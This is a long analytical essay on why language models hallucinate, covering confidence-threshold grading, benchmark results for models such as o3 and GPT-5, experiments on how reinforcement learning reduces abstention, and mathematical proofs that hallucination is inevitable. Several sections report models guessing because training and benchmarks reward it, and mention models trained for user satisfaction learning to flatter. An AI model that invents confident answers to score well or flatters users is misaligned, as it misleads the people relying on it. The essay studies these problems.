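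| Grading | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (t = 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 | Answer |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |

The September 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2. It should be 3, since 0.75/0.25 is 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would do better to answer, even though it is instructed to abstain.

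The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent scheme in which errors score zero and abstaining earns t points. At t = 0.75, the model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 points on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues find this scheme easier to explain, and a small trial of the version with penalties suggested that models perform similarly under both.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, which the *Nature* paper traces to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Several national exams have used it, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question and building it into the tests that developers already care about.

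The argument for stating the penalty is that no single penalty is right, because the harm from an error depends on the user and the task. In its guidelines for its models, OpenAI says only that a correct answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. Suppose one developer tunes a model to answer when it is at least 50% sure, and another sets the bar at 90%. If the test hides its penalty, which model wins may depend on the penalty its designers chose, which is unfair to the loser. If each question states its confidence threshold, t, the same model can guess freely at t = 0 and hold back at t = 0.9, so one model could be the best at every setting. The test is then fair even if the thresholds are arbitrary.

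Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *BAS* (2026) uses the same penalty, but it works from the confidence a model reports to determine whether the model should answer at each threshold, then averages the scores over all thresholds. Evaluators can give some thresholds more weight for safety-critical uses.

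The argument for changing mainstream tests, rather than only adding hallucination tests, is that the two create conflicting incentives. One new test can stop a model from beginning too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its score on other tests. But abstaining lowers its score on every binary test, so a developer who improves a model's result on one hallucination test may lower its scores on many others. Stanford's 2025 AI Index noted that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction". Adding confidence targets to a test such as SWE-bench would remove the conflict on that test.

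### How scores could shape a model

A model doesn't normally learn from its score on a benchmark such as Humanity's Last Exam the way it learns from its training text, and OpenAI concedes in its companion post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument therefore needs an indirect link between benchmark scores and the model's behavior.

Kalai and colleagues emphasize selection as the link between grading and guessing. Developers try many combinations of data, architecture and training method, and keep those that score well. To illustrate this, the *Nature* paper tests a simple safeguard on four reasoning models. Each model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system abstains. The table shows the results when the questions include no information about scoring.

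| | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Accuracy minus error rate, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the safeguard if choosing by accuracy, but adopt it if subtracting a point for each error. Judging by the figures, GPT-5's errors fell from 44% to 14% of questions, while its accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

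When the researchers stated the scoring in the prompt, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless at zero, so there they replaced the abstention step with a prompt that picks the better of two answers, and any gain in accuracy came from having a second attempt. The experiment shows what a developer who followed the scores would do, but not how often real developers have rejected such safeguards because of scores.

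Training rewards link grading to guessing more directly, because they often work like binary tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a response earns a reward only if its number matches the correct one, so declining earns the same zero as a wrong number. If one response in the group reaches the right number by luck, training reinforces it at the expense of any response that declined. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that the resulting habit of guessing carries over to questions where declining would be right. In a talk on his work with Kalai, Santosh Vempala similarly said that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error and so destroys calibration.

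The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #133*, also mostly blames the feedback a model gets from people or from another AI. He thinks the solution is straightforward in principle, though not easy, and is to design evaluation and training so that never hallucinating is the winning strategy. If he is right, new leaderboards would not help unless developers also changed their training rewards.

Developers can also resist this incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, evidently accepting that in exchange for fewer errors. Even for those who accept the argument, grading may be only part of the explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists grading as one of four sources of hallucination, alongside flawed data, the limits of computation and learning, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

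### Whether people want "I don't know"

Even if every benchmark adopted confidence targets, developers would still reward assistants for responses that human raters prefer. If raters prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance, training will keep rewarding guesses. Mohsin and colleagues connect binary grading with this kind of training, which they say can make models overconfident. WildBench's instructions show how easily such a preference can enter a scoring system unintentionally, since a grader who looks for helpfulness will tend to mark down a response that gives the user nothing.

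Training on human feedback reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, which raters can often recognize. It is probably least effective against the obscure errors that the theorem on rare facts predicts, such as invented birthdays, because they look just like real ones.

In a 2025 article, Wei Xing argues that customers, like raters, may favor confident answers. If ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, Xing argues, users would probably abandon it quickly. Xing compares this to an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with confident readings, even when those readings were wrong.

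The comparison is suggestive, but engaging less with a display is much less drastic than abandoning a product. The 30% figure is also less well supported than it seems. Xing calls it a conservative estimate based on the OpenAI paper's analysis, but the paper's 20% is a hypothetical figure about birthdays, not an estimate of what people ask chatbots. Many requests, such as editing a letter, don't depend on obscure facts.

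Users could also adjust how often a model abstains by changing the confidence target. Someone who wants ideas could set it at zero, and a doctor could set it at 0.9. A model that abstains can still give the user some information. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) tells a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't, then add its best guess with a confidence figure.

Xing also objects that a system that estimates its own uncertainty has to consider several possible responses, which would be too expensive for a free or cheap service that handles millions of queries a day. He makes an exception for uses such as medical diagnosis and financial trading, where errors cost more than the extra computation.

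The safeguard in the *Nature* paper partly supports him, since it requires two answers and a comparison where an ordinary chatbot produces one answer. But a model can also learn to abstain without it, as GPT-5-mini did on most SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues had already argued, in the companion post, that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori. A model with some Māori may need more computation, because it has to determine whether it has enough to answer. Some models may also fail to act on the confidence they have. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) measures the gap between what models score when errors are penalized and what they would score if they acted on their stated confidence.

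The *Nature* paper, published seven months after Xing's article, does not resolve the problem of user preferences. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence threshold in real prompts, so tests that don't state one are closer to ordinary use. A model could therefore follow every stated threshold and still guess when someone asks what "PGGB" stands for without giving one. The developer has to choose a default for that case, and if Xing is right about customers, commercial pressure will push the developer toward guessing.

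## The case that hallucinations are not understood

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025. In the company's own tests, o3 answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, o1, but also made more things up. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, gives results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts.

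| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA, no answer | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA, no answer | 9% | 0% | 1% |

The "no answer" rows come from subtraction and assume that OpenAI counted right and wrong answers as shares of all questions.

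OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly on PersonQA because smaller models have less knowledge. It had no such explanation for o3, which had about twice o1's error rate on the same test. It observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, and added that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results."

That admission is the best evidence that hallucinations are not understood, because it came from the people who had built the model and knew how they had trained it. If the causes were well known, they should have been able to predict the rise, or at least explain it afterwards.

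The press made broader claims than OpenAI, which had admitted only that it could not explain a difference between two of its models. A New York Times subheading, reproduced in beSpacific's *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse*, read "Even the companies don't know why". The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse* widened this to "no one knows why it is happening". An OpenAI spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, denied that hallucinations were "inherently more prevalent in reasoning models".

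Researchers offered several explanations for hallucinations. Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh told the Times that models trained hard on one task start to forget others, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Sources* (2025). The blog also reports the idea that errors accumulate when a model works in steps, because it can go wrong at each one. The newsletter Interconnects, in *OpenAI's o3*, blamed over-optimization, in which a model trained hard to earn a reward picks up strange habits. A defender of the technology told Axios, in *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), that o3 hallucinates more because it takes "more swings at the plate".

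Reading a model's reasoning may not settle which of these is right. Aryo Pradipta Gema, a researcher at Edinburgh and a fellow at Anthropic, told the Times that what a system says it is thinking is not necessarily what it is thinking. Hannaneh Hajishirzi of the University of Washington helped build a tool that traces a model's behavior back to its training data. The tool can't explain everything, and she concluded that "we still don't know how these models work exactly."

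### The lawyer who never writes "I don't know"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), they do not treat hallucinations as a complete mystery.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a legal brief. Real lawyers cite real cases in their briefs and never write "I don't actually know the relevant case law, sorry". When a model trained to predict such text doesn't know the precedents, inventing a case with a plausible name, court and year gets it closer to a real brief than admitting ignorance would, so training reinforces whatever produces the fake citation. Yudkowsky and Soares think this can happen even when the user asks the model to say "I don't know", because the model is in effect playing a lawyer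 who knows the precedent and has no reason to admit ignorance.

They say it is "anyone's guess" what this pressure built inside the model. The model might have something like a desire to imitate people closely. It might instead have sixteen motivations that happen to add up to imitation in this case, or machinery that "motivation" describes badly. Any of these could produce the same fake citation, but they might lead to different behavior in a new situation or under further training.

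They also think nobody knows how hard the problem is to fix. One clever trick might be enough, or it might take an idea as disruptive as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Many people are looking for a fix because it would be very lucrative. That could mean a solution is close, or that the problem is unusually hard, since several years of effort haven't solved it.

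They also see hallucination as a small case of a more dangerous problem. Training produced a model that sounds like a confident lawyer, but the user wanted a usable brief. They expect gaps like this to have huge consequences in smarter systems. Other kinds of training could in theory close the gap, but they say that training for user satisfaction has taught models to flatter people, and the models still hallucinate.

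This last argument would hold even if researchers understood the machinery. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar gap in their case against current grading. The evidence on instructions is mixed. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays despite an instruction to answer only if it knew, which fits the lawyer story. But GPT-5-mini often abstained on SimpleQA without any such instruction, so later training can teach a model to abstain.

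### Does answering more questions explain o3?

OpenAI's remark about "more claims" explains much of the increase in wrong answers from o1 to o3. On PersonQA, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and got three-quarters of those right, while o3 attempted 92%. That 29-point increase is made up of 12 points of right answers and 17 of wrong ones, so if o3 matched o1 on the questions both attempted, it got about 41% of the extra ones right. We would expect this from a model that has stopped declining harder questions. It also explains why the effect was smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 already answered nearly everything.

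The totals can't prove that this happened. o3 may have learned many answers that o1 lacked while getting wrong some that o1 got right. Only a question-by-question comparison would show whether it did, and the system card doesn't include one.

Even if the arithmetic is right, it doesn't explain why o3 abstained so much less than o1. Kalai and colleagues' account of grading suggests an answer, since binary rewards should gradually reduce abstention. But OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and o1 was ranked on much the same leaderboards, yet it declined to answer 37% of PersonQA questions. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini also abstains often, and Kalai and colleagues themselves report that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons. A pressure common to all these models can't by itself explain why they differ. An explanation would require knowing what OpenAI changed between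 o1 and o3, and the system card describes the training too generally to show this.

Kalai and colleagues published their account five months after o3 came out, so it explains o3 only after the fact. But researchers can test its predictions on models they train themselves. Rewarding only correct answers should reduce abstention, and training on questions that call for abstention should restore it.

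### Experiments on abstention

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how often models refused math problems that were unanswerable because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning cut refusals by more than 80% in some cases. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training, the models largely recovered their ability to refuse, with little loss on solvable problems. The benefit carried over to factual questions. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released models, because the researchers changed the training and the behavior changed as a result.

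*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect by following an open model, Tülu 3, through each stage of its post-training. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the prompt omits the dog's weight. Training on example answers and then on human preferences increased abstention on most kinds of question. The final stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, reduced it. The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

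Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants that developers built them from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and less even in math and science, where such models are strongest. Their reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing information missing from the question. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer models and also attributes it to reasoning training.

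However, the two reasoning models in that comparison were trained to imitate written-out reasoning, not trained with rewards. A habit of answering everything can evidently pass from one model to another through examples, so changing the reward in a model's own training may not be enough to prevent it.

It is also easier for a model to notice that a prompt omits a dog's weight, which takes careful reading, than to notice that it doesn't know a politician's birthplace, which requires judging its own knowledge. PersonQA tests the second ability. These experiments make the grading account of o3 considerably more likely, but none of them involved o3.

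### Experiments on factual errors

It is much less clear whether reasoning training also makes models worse at facts. In May 2025, two groups compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and got opposite results. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that R1 hallucinated more, while *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 was more accurate.

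| Test | Study | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), truthful | Li and Ng | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval (choosing between two answers), right | Li and Ng | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA (questions in Chinese), truthful | Li and Ng | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts), right | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA (general trivia), right | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% |

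Both could be correct, since the tests measure different things. Reasoning may help a model recall facts but make it worse at rejecting tempting falsehoods. But some of Li and Ng's scores are odd. On HaluEval, where random guessing would score about 50%, a small model trained to imitate R1 scored 11.6%. Ignorance alone can't produce a score that low, so unusable replies probably account for part of it. In the same results, OpenAI's o1 did better than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three tests.

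Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. Most of the errors came from a false step in the reasoning. They blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, and propose three ways such rewards could do harm.

The first problem is that the training signal is noisy. Suppose a model has a probability p of producing a correct answer, which earns 1 point, while a wrong one earns nothing. If a correct answer changes the model by an amount G, the average change is pG and its standard deviation is G√(p(1−p)). The ratio of noise to signal is therefore √((1−p)/p), which is 1 when p is one half and about 10 when p is 1%. On hard questions, most attempts leave the model unchanged and an occasional one changes it sharply. Li and Ng also argue that a model must keep varying its answers to find those that earn rewards, and that this randomness leads to more false statements.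 Finally, a model that is certain of a wrong answer never tries the right one, so it never gets a signal to change.

This shows that training can be unstable and can get stuck, but not that either problem caused R1's errors. Getting stuck better explains why an old error persists than why a new one appears. Li and Ng's remedy was to reward each reasoning step that agreed with evidence from Wikipedia and penalize each step that contradicted it. A small Qwen model that received this training alongside ordinary training on math problems went from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA. It also beat a version trained on final answers alone on both tests they used to compare the two. These results support their criticism of the reward but don't establish which of the three mechanisms mattered.

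Yao and colleagues think the order of training matters most. Accuracy rose on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA in all four models whose developers trained them first on examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone usually lowered accuracy, in one case from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Training on the examples alone lowered the average score of all five models tested, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues did not train any of these models themselves, so differences in data or model size could partly explain the results.

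They also looked for habits that might explain the errors. Some models repeated the same flawed line of thought until they ran out of space, and others reasoned their way to one answer and then gave a different one. In the worst-affected model, the first habit appeared in about 18% of wrong SimpleQA answers and the second in about 5%, so most errors involved neither. Forgetting did not explain the errors well either, because the model whose internal values changed most in training was one of those that improved. Yao and colleagues also report that poor training erases internal signs of uncertainty, but nine of the ten figures for that test are identical to TriviaQA accuracies elsewhere in the paper, which suggests a mistake.

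Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, which is their study's main limitation for the o3 question. By that standard o3 hallucinated less than o1 because it got more questions right, so the study can't explain the rise in hallucination that OpenAI reported.

Later work counts against the idea that errors simply accumulate as a model thinks for longer. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' answers against a simulated world whose contents are fully known. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions both with reasoning off and with it set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose slightly, from 7.2% to 8.1% at the maximum setting, mostly because its rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

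Researchers in 2026 still describe large gaps in understanding. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) calls how hallucinations develop in reasoning models "largely unexplored", and *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) says existing methods give limited insight into how hallucinations arise over several steps. Both papers introduce a new method, which is a reason to stress what earlier work missed. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), makes the more definite claim that reinforcement learning systematically reduces abstention.

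### Getting known facts wrong

The statistical account is strongest when a model lacks a fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether models also make errors when they have the facts they need.

Hu and colleagues paired scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, they wrote a description that fitted both scientists, added one fact that ruled one of them out, and asked the model to choose between the two names. For example, a prompt might describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. A model might still pick Einstein because he is so closely associated with relativity. They also asked about the deciding facts separately, to see whether the model got them right. There were 2,925 questions, and the models had no access to search.

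| | Errors, low → high thinking | Share of errors with both facts known, low → high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% → 6.2% | 61% → 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% → 10.6% | 55% → 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% → 3.1% | 78% → 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% → 10.3% | 58% → 53% |

In six of the eight settings, the model answered separate questions about both deciding facts correctly in more than half of the cases it got wrong. It missed both questions in at most 5.5% of those cases. When the prompt included both scientists' full profiles, errors almost disappeared. Missing knowledge still mattered, since every model did worse when it missed at least one of the separate questions, and some correct answers to those questions may have been lucky. But the results are good evidence of a cause beyond rare facts, which is that a model can hold the relevant information and fail to use it when two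 candidates compete.

The same thing happened with everyday choices. Someone who wants to use a car wash 50 meters away has to drive there, but many models recommend walking because the distance is short. On 500 similar questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Kalai and colleagues' Is-It-Valid bound allows for such errors in a base model, but it can't explain why Claude picked the wrong scientist. Hu and colleagues propose that common associations in the training text override rarer ones. In their model, the odds of the tempting answer against the right one depend mainly on how often each association appeared in training. Their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change those odds. This is a large assumption, because the prompt contains the fact that should decide between the two answers, and they acknowledge that it won't always hold.

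In every setting Hu and colleagues tested, models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was better known than the right one. This rules out the simplest version of the idea, that models just prefer famous names. The researchers conclude that the errors stem from specific associations, such as between a person and an award, but they could not measure how often these appear in the training data of commercial models. They describe their evidence as behavioral and do not claim that frequency is the only cause.

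The study also leaves out open-ended fabrication, such as invented birthdays, and failures to abstain. These may need a different remedy. *REIN* (2026) separates reasoning errors from gaps in knowledge, training models to check their reasoning to address the errors and to abstain when they lack the knowledge.

### What each side means by "understood"

Kalai and colleagues mean that they can identify the statistical pressures behind hallucinations. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such pressures exist, and their example of the lawyer illustrates one. But like Hajishirzi, they want to know how the model works internally, so an experiment like Shi and colleagues', which restores refusals without explaining what changed inside the model, would not satisfy them.

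OpenAI's statement in April 2025 was about the narrower, more practical question of why one model made things up more often than the last, so it doesn't conflict with the company's later claim to understand the statistical mechanisms. "No one knows why it is happening" was too sweeping even in 2025, when the theorem on rare facts was already two years old, but it was a fair description of o3. OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production, so that model's higher rate may never be fully explained.

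## The case that hallucinations can never be eliminated

Even a complete explanation of hallucinations might not provide a way to eliminate them. Several groups of researchers argue, mostly with mathematical proofs, that no language model can be free of them, whatever its design or training. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that Wikipedia and the press have presented these proofs as showing a fundamental limit of language models. The proofs' assumptions determine how much they matter to someone using a chatbot. Some require the model to answer every question, and all of them involve infinitely many possible questions or statements and concern the worst case.

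### A truth that contradicts every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that turns any question into an answer. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer and call the rule that assigns those answers the ground truth. They say a model hallucinates if it always gets at least one question wrong, however long it trains. This definition covers errors of every kind, regardless of how confident or plausible the answer is.

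Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

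The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal, which are in bold. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, Model 2 about question 2 and Model 3 about question 3. The same construction works for an endless list of models and questions, as long as a program can generate the list. Xu and colleagues give each stage of a model's training its own row, so the model still differs from the ground truth on at least one question after a million examples, and more training doesn't change that.

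They also prove a stronger version, in which every model is wrong infinitely often. They set the correct answer to question 10 to differ from the answers of the first ten models, the correct answer to question 11 to differ from those of the first eleven, and so on. (The questions must be open-ended, because the models could between them give both yes and no.) Model 10 is then wrong about question 10 and every question after it. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by reasoning step by step or checking its work.

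The proof is valid, but it shows less than its title suggests. It shows that for any list of models there is some truth that they all get wrong, but that truth depends on the list. A program can compute the bottom row of the table by running the models and changing their answers, so a model that gets every question right exists outside the list. Suzuki and colleagues prove a version in which every possible model gets the same truth wrong, but it has to be a truth that no program can compute. Most of the facts that people ask chatbots about, such as the capital of France, can be computed and don't depend on what chatbots answer.

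Xu and colleagues also give examples that don't rely on a contrived truth. A model that spends a limited time on each answer can't list every string of *n* letters that uses only *a* and *b*, because there are 2ⁿ of them, which is more than a million when *n* is 20. Such failures are easy to foresee, and a model could decline the task or write a short program to do it. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply to models that receive information about the truth from sources other than training examples, such as search engines or databases, which many chatbots can now use.

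### What undecidability adds

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) argues that errors can enter at every stage, from the collection of training data to the final fact-check. The argument relies mainly on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it in every case.

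Undecidability makes some errors inevitable if a chatbot must always answer. Suppose it must say yes or no whenever someone asks whether a program will stop. A programmer could write a program that asks the chatbot about itself and then does the opposite of what the chatbot predicts, so either answer would be wrong. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, say it follows trivially that any chatbot must hallucinate if it accepts questions about code and always answers. They add that Alan Turing discussed the point in 1950. The argument doesn't rely on an invented truth, because the program either stops or doesn't, but it fails if the chatbot can say "I don't know".

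Banerjee and colleagues argue for a much broader conclusion, covering ordinary facts and every possible safeguard, but their proofs don't establish it. They argue that because nobody can predict in general when a model will stop writing, the model can't predict what it will write, so it might write anything, including falsehoods. But an unpredictable program can still be reliable. For example, a program could search through all possible proofs in arithmetic and print each statement it proves. No general method can predict whether it will ever print a given statement, yet if its axioms are true, it will never print a false one.

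Their proof about retrieving facts contains a slip. They suppose a procedure can tell whether a program accepts one particular string and no others, and assume that the same procedure would reveal whether a program accepts that string at all. It wouldn't, because a program that accepts the string may accept others too. The slip is easy to fix by first changing the program so that it rejects every other string. But even the fixed proof shows only that no single procedure can check every possible program, not that any particular model will retrieve the wrong fact.

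To show that training data can never be complete, Banerjee and colleagues consider a model whose output states that some facts are missing from its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, it can't be verified from the training data, so they also count it as a hallucination. Few people would call a true statement a hallucination. The proof also assumes that the model makes the statement.

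Their argument about fact-checking starts from an ideal model that gives the perfect response to every prompt. They claim that no checker could always turn a real model's answer into the ideal model's answer in a limited number of steps. But if the ideal model existed, the checker could return that model's answer, and the ideal model would be a language model that never hallucinates.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their claims with a prompt they gave to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It asks for a random five-word sentence, preceded by a notice that five more words are left, preceded by a notice that ten more are left, and so on for as long as possible. The correct text would have no beginning, so no model could write it, but all of them produced something anyway. The correct response was to point out that the task was impossible, and the mathematics does not rule out that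 response.

Banerjee and colleagues claim only that the probability of hallucination is never zero. They don't estimate how often models must hallucinate, and they accept that better models may hallucinate less.

### Validity and breadth

Another group of results concerns a program that sees examples of valid statements and has to produce new ones, rather than answer questions. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan set out this problem in 2024, building on 1960s work on language learning.

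In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, a language is a set of valid strings, which can stand for all true statements. A program has to learn an unknown language K, knowing only that K is on an infinite list of candidates. It sees more and more strings from K but never an invalid one. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is both new and valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one program can succeed for any such list. So a program can eventually stop producing invalid strings and still produce new ones. However, their program does this by producing an increasingly narrow range of strings.

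Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a program could avoid that loss. Let Sₙ be the *n* random examples that the program has seen, and let supp(Gₙ) be the set of all strings that it then has any chance of producing. They define two properties:

- Consistency: the probability that supp(Gₙ) contains only strings from K that are not in Sₙ approaches 1 as *n* grows.
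- Breadth: the probability that supp(Gₙ) contains every string from K that is not in Sₙ approaches 1 as *n* grows.

A program without consistency hallucinates, and a program without breadth leaves out some valid statements. For some lists of candidates, no program can eventually work out from valid examples alone which candidate is K. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that most interesting lists are like this. The main theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues is that, for every such list, no program that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can have both consistency and breadth. Later work extended the result to other kinds of program.

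For example, suppose the strings are integers, and K contains either every integer or every integer from some unknown lower limit upward. A program trained on examples no lower than −7 can safely produce new, ever larger numbers forever. But if the limit is −7, producing −8 is a hallucination, and if there is no limit, a program that never goes below −7 lacks breadth because it misses infinitely many valid numbers. More examples can't settle which case is true, because a lower number could always appear later.

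This is closer to a chatbot's real difficulty than the diagonal argument is, because the truth doesn't depend on what the model says. Kalavasis and colleagues also consider Xu and colleagues' definition of hallucination far too demanding. In their view it requires a model to identify the truth completely, which is like predicting the next digit in an arbitrary sequence of 0s and 1s.

But consistency and breadth are both all-or-nothing. A program fails at consistency if it would produce even one falsehood in a trillion statements, and at breadth if there is even one true statement it can never produce. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often a model must hallucinate. Allowing the program to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't remove the conflict, at least for programs that eventually stop changing, but allowing it to miss infinitely many can. Kleinberg and Wei later designed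 an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a meaningful fraction of K.

Kalavasis and colleagues also found that the program can have both properties if it is given invalid strings labeled as invalid. It can then choose the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Any wrong candidate ahead of K will eventually conflict with a label, so the program will reach K. In the example with numbers, one label marking −8 as invalid would show that K has a lower limit. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for post-training, in which people can mark a model's statements as wrong.

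### Next-word prediction and truth

People also argue, less formally, that a program that only predicts the next word has no notion of truth. Sourav Banerjee, Ayushi Agarwal and Saloni Singla make this argument alongside their proofs, writing that a language model "has not learned to think and has no concept of truth" and has only learned to imitate the products of thought. If so, the model has no basis for choosing a true statement over a false one that sounds right.

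Kalai and colleagues reply that people also produce words one at a time. The probability of any text equals the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. Banerjee and colleagues give the same formula. A system that gave all its probability to true statements could therefore write them word by word. Kalai and colleagues' bound on base-model errors also holds no matter how a model produces its text.

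The argument is stronger as a claim about training. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and that goal doesn't distinguish true statements from equally common false ones. But post-training can reward a model for being right or for admitting ignorance, so the argument doesn't show that every later version must hallucinate. Knowing that a model writes one word at a time also doesn't tell us whether it has some internal representation of truth, because that depends on how the network works.

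### A program that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues respond to all claims that hallucinations are inevitable with the imaginary program described earlier, which uses a database of answers and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. They hold that errors are inevitable only in base models calibrated to their training text.

The program doesn't refute Xu and colleagues' proof, because by their definition "I don't know" is an error whenever the ground truth is something else. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they say that if it answers any question that wasn't in its training data, "it will hallucinate in some formal world", which for the calculator would have to be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11.

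One objection is that the program is nearly useless. Kalavasis and colleagues make a similar point about a model that says only "I am a language model", and Bastounis and colleagues observe that an AI that always says "I don't know" is reliable but not particularly useful. The database program is more useful than either, but it couldn't summarize a letter or answer a question its designers hadn't anticipated.

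The objection is fair, but anyone who makes it accepts that a system can avoid hallucinations by answering less. Designers could make such a system more useful by adding questions to its database, or by adding other tools as dependable as the calculator. The dispute is then about how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

### What remains once a model can abstain

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers a system that can answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". Only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination. Imamura asks how large a set of questions the system can answer with "yes" or "no" if it is never wrong.

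Given a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. This is because its "yes" answers would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians had shown by the 1950s that no program can do this.

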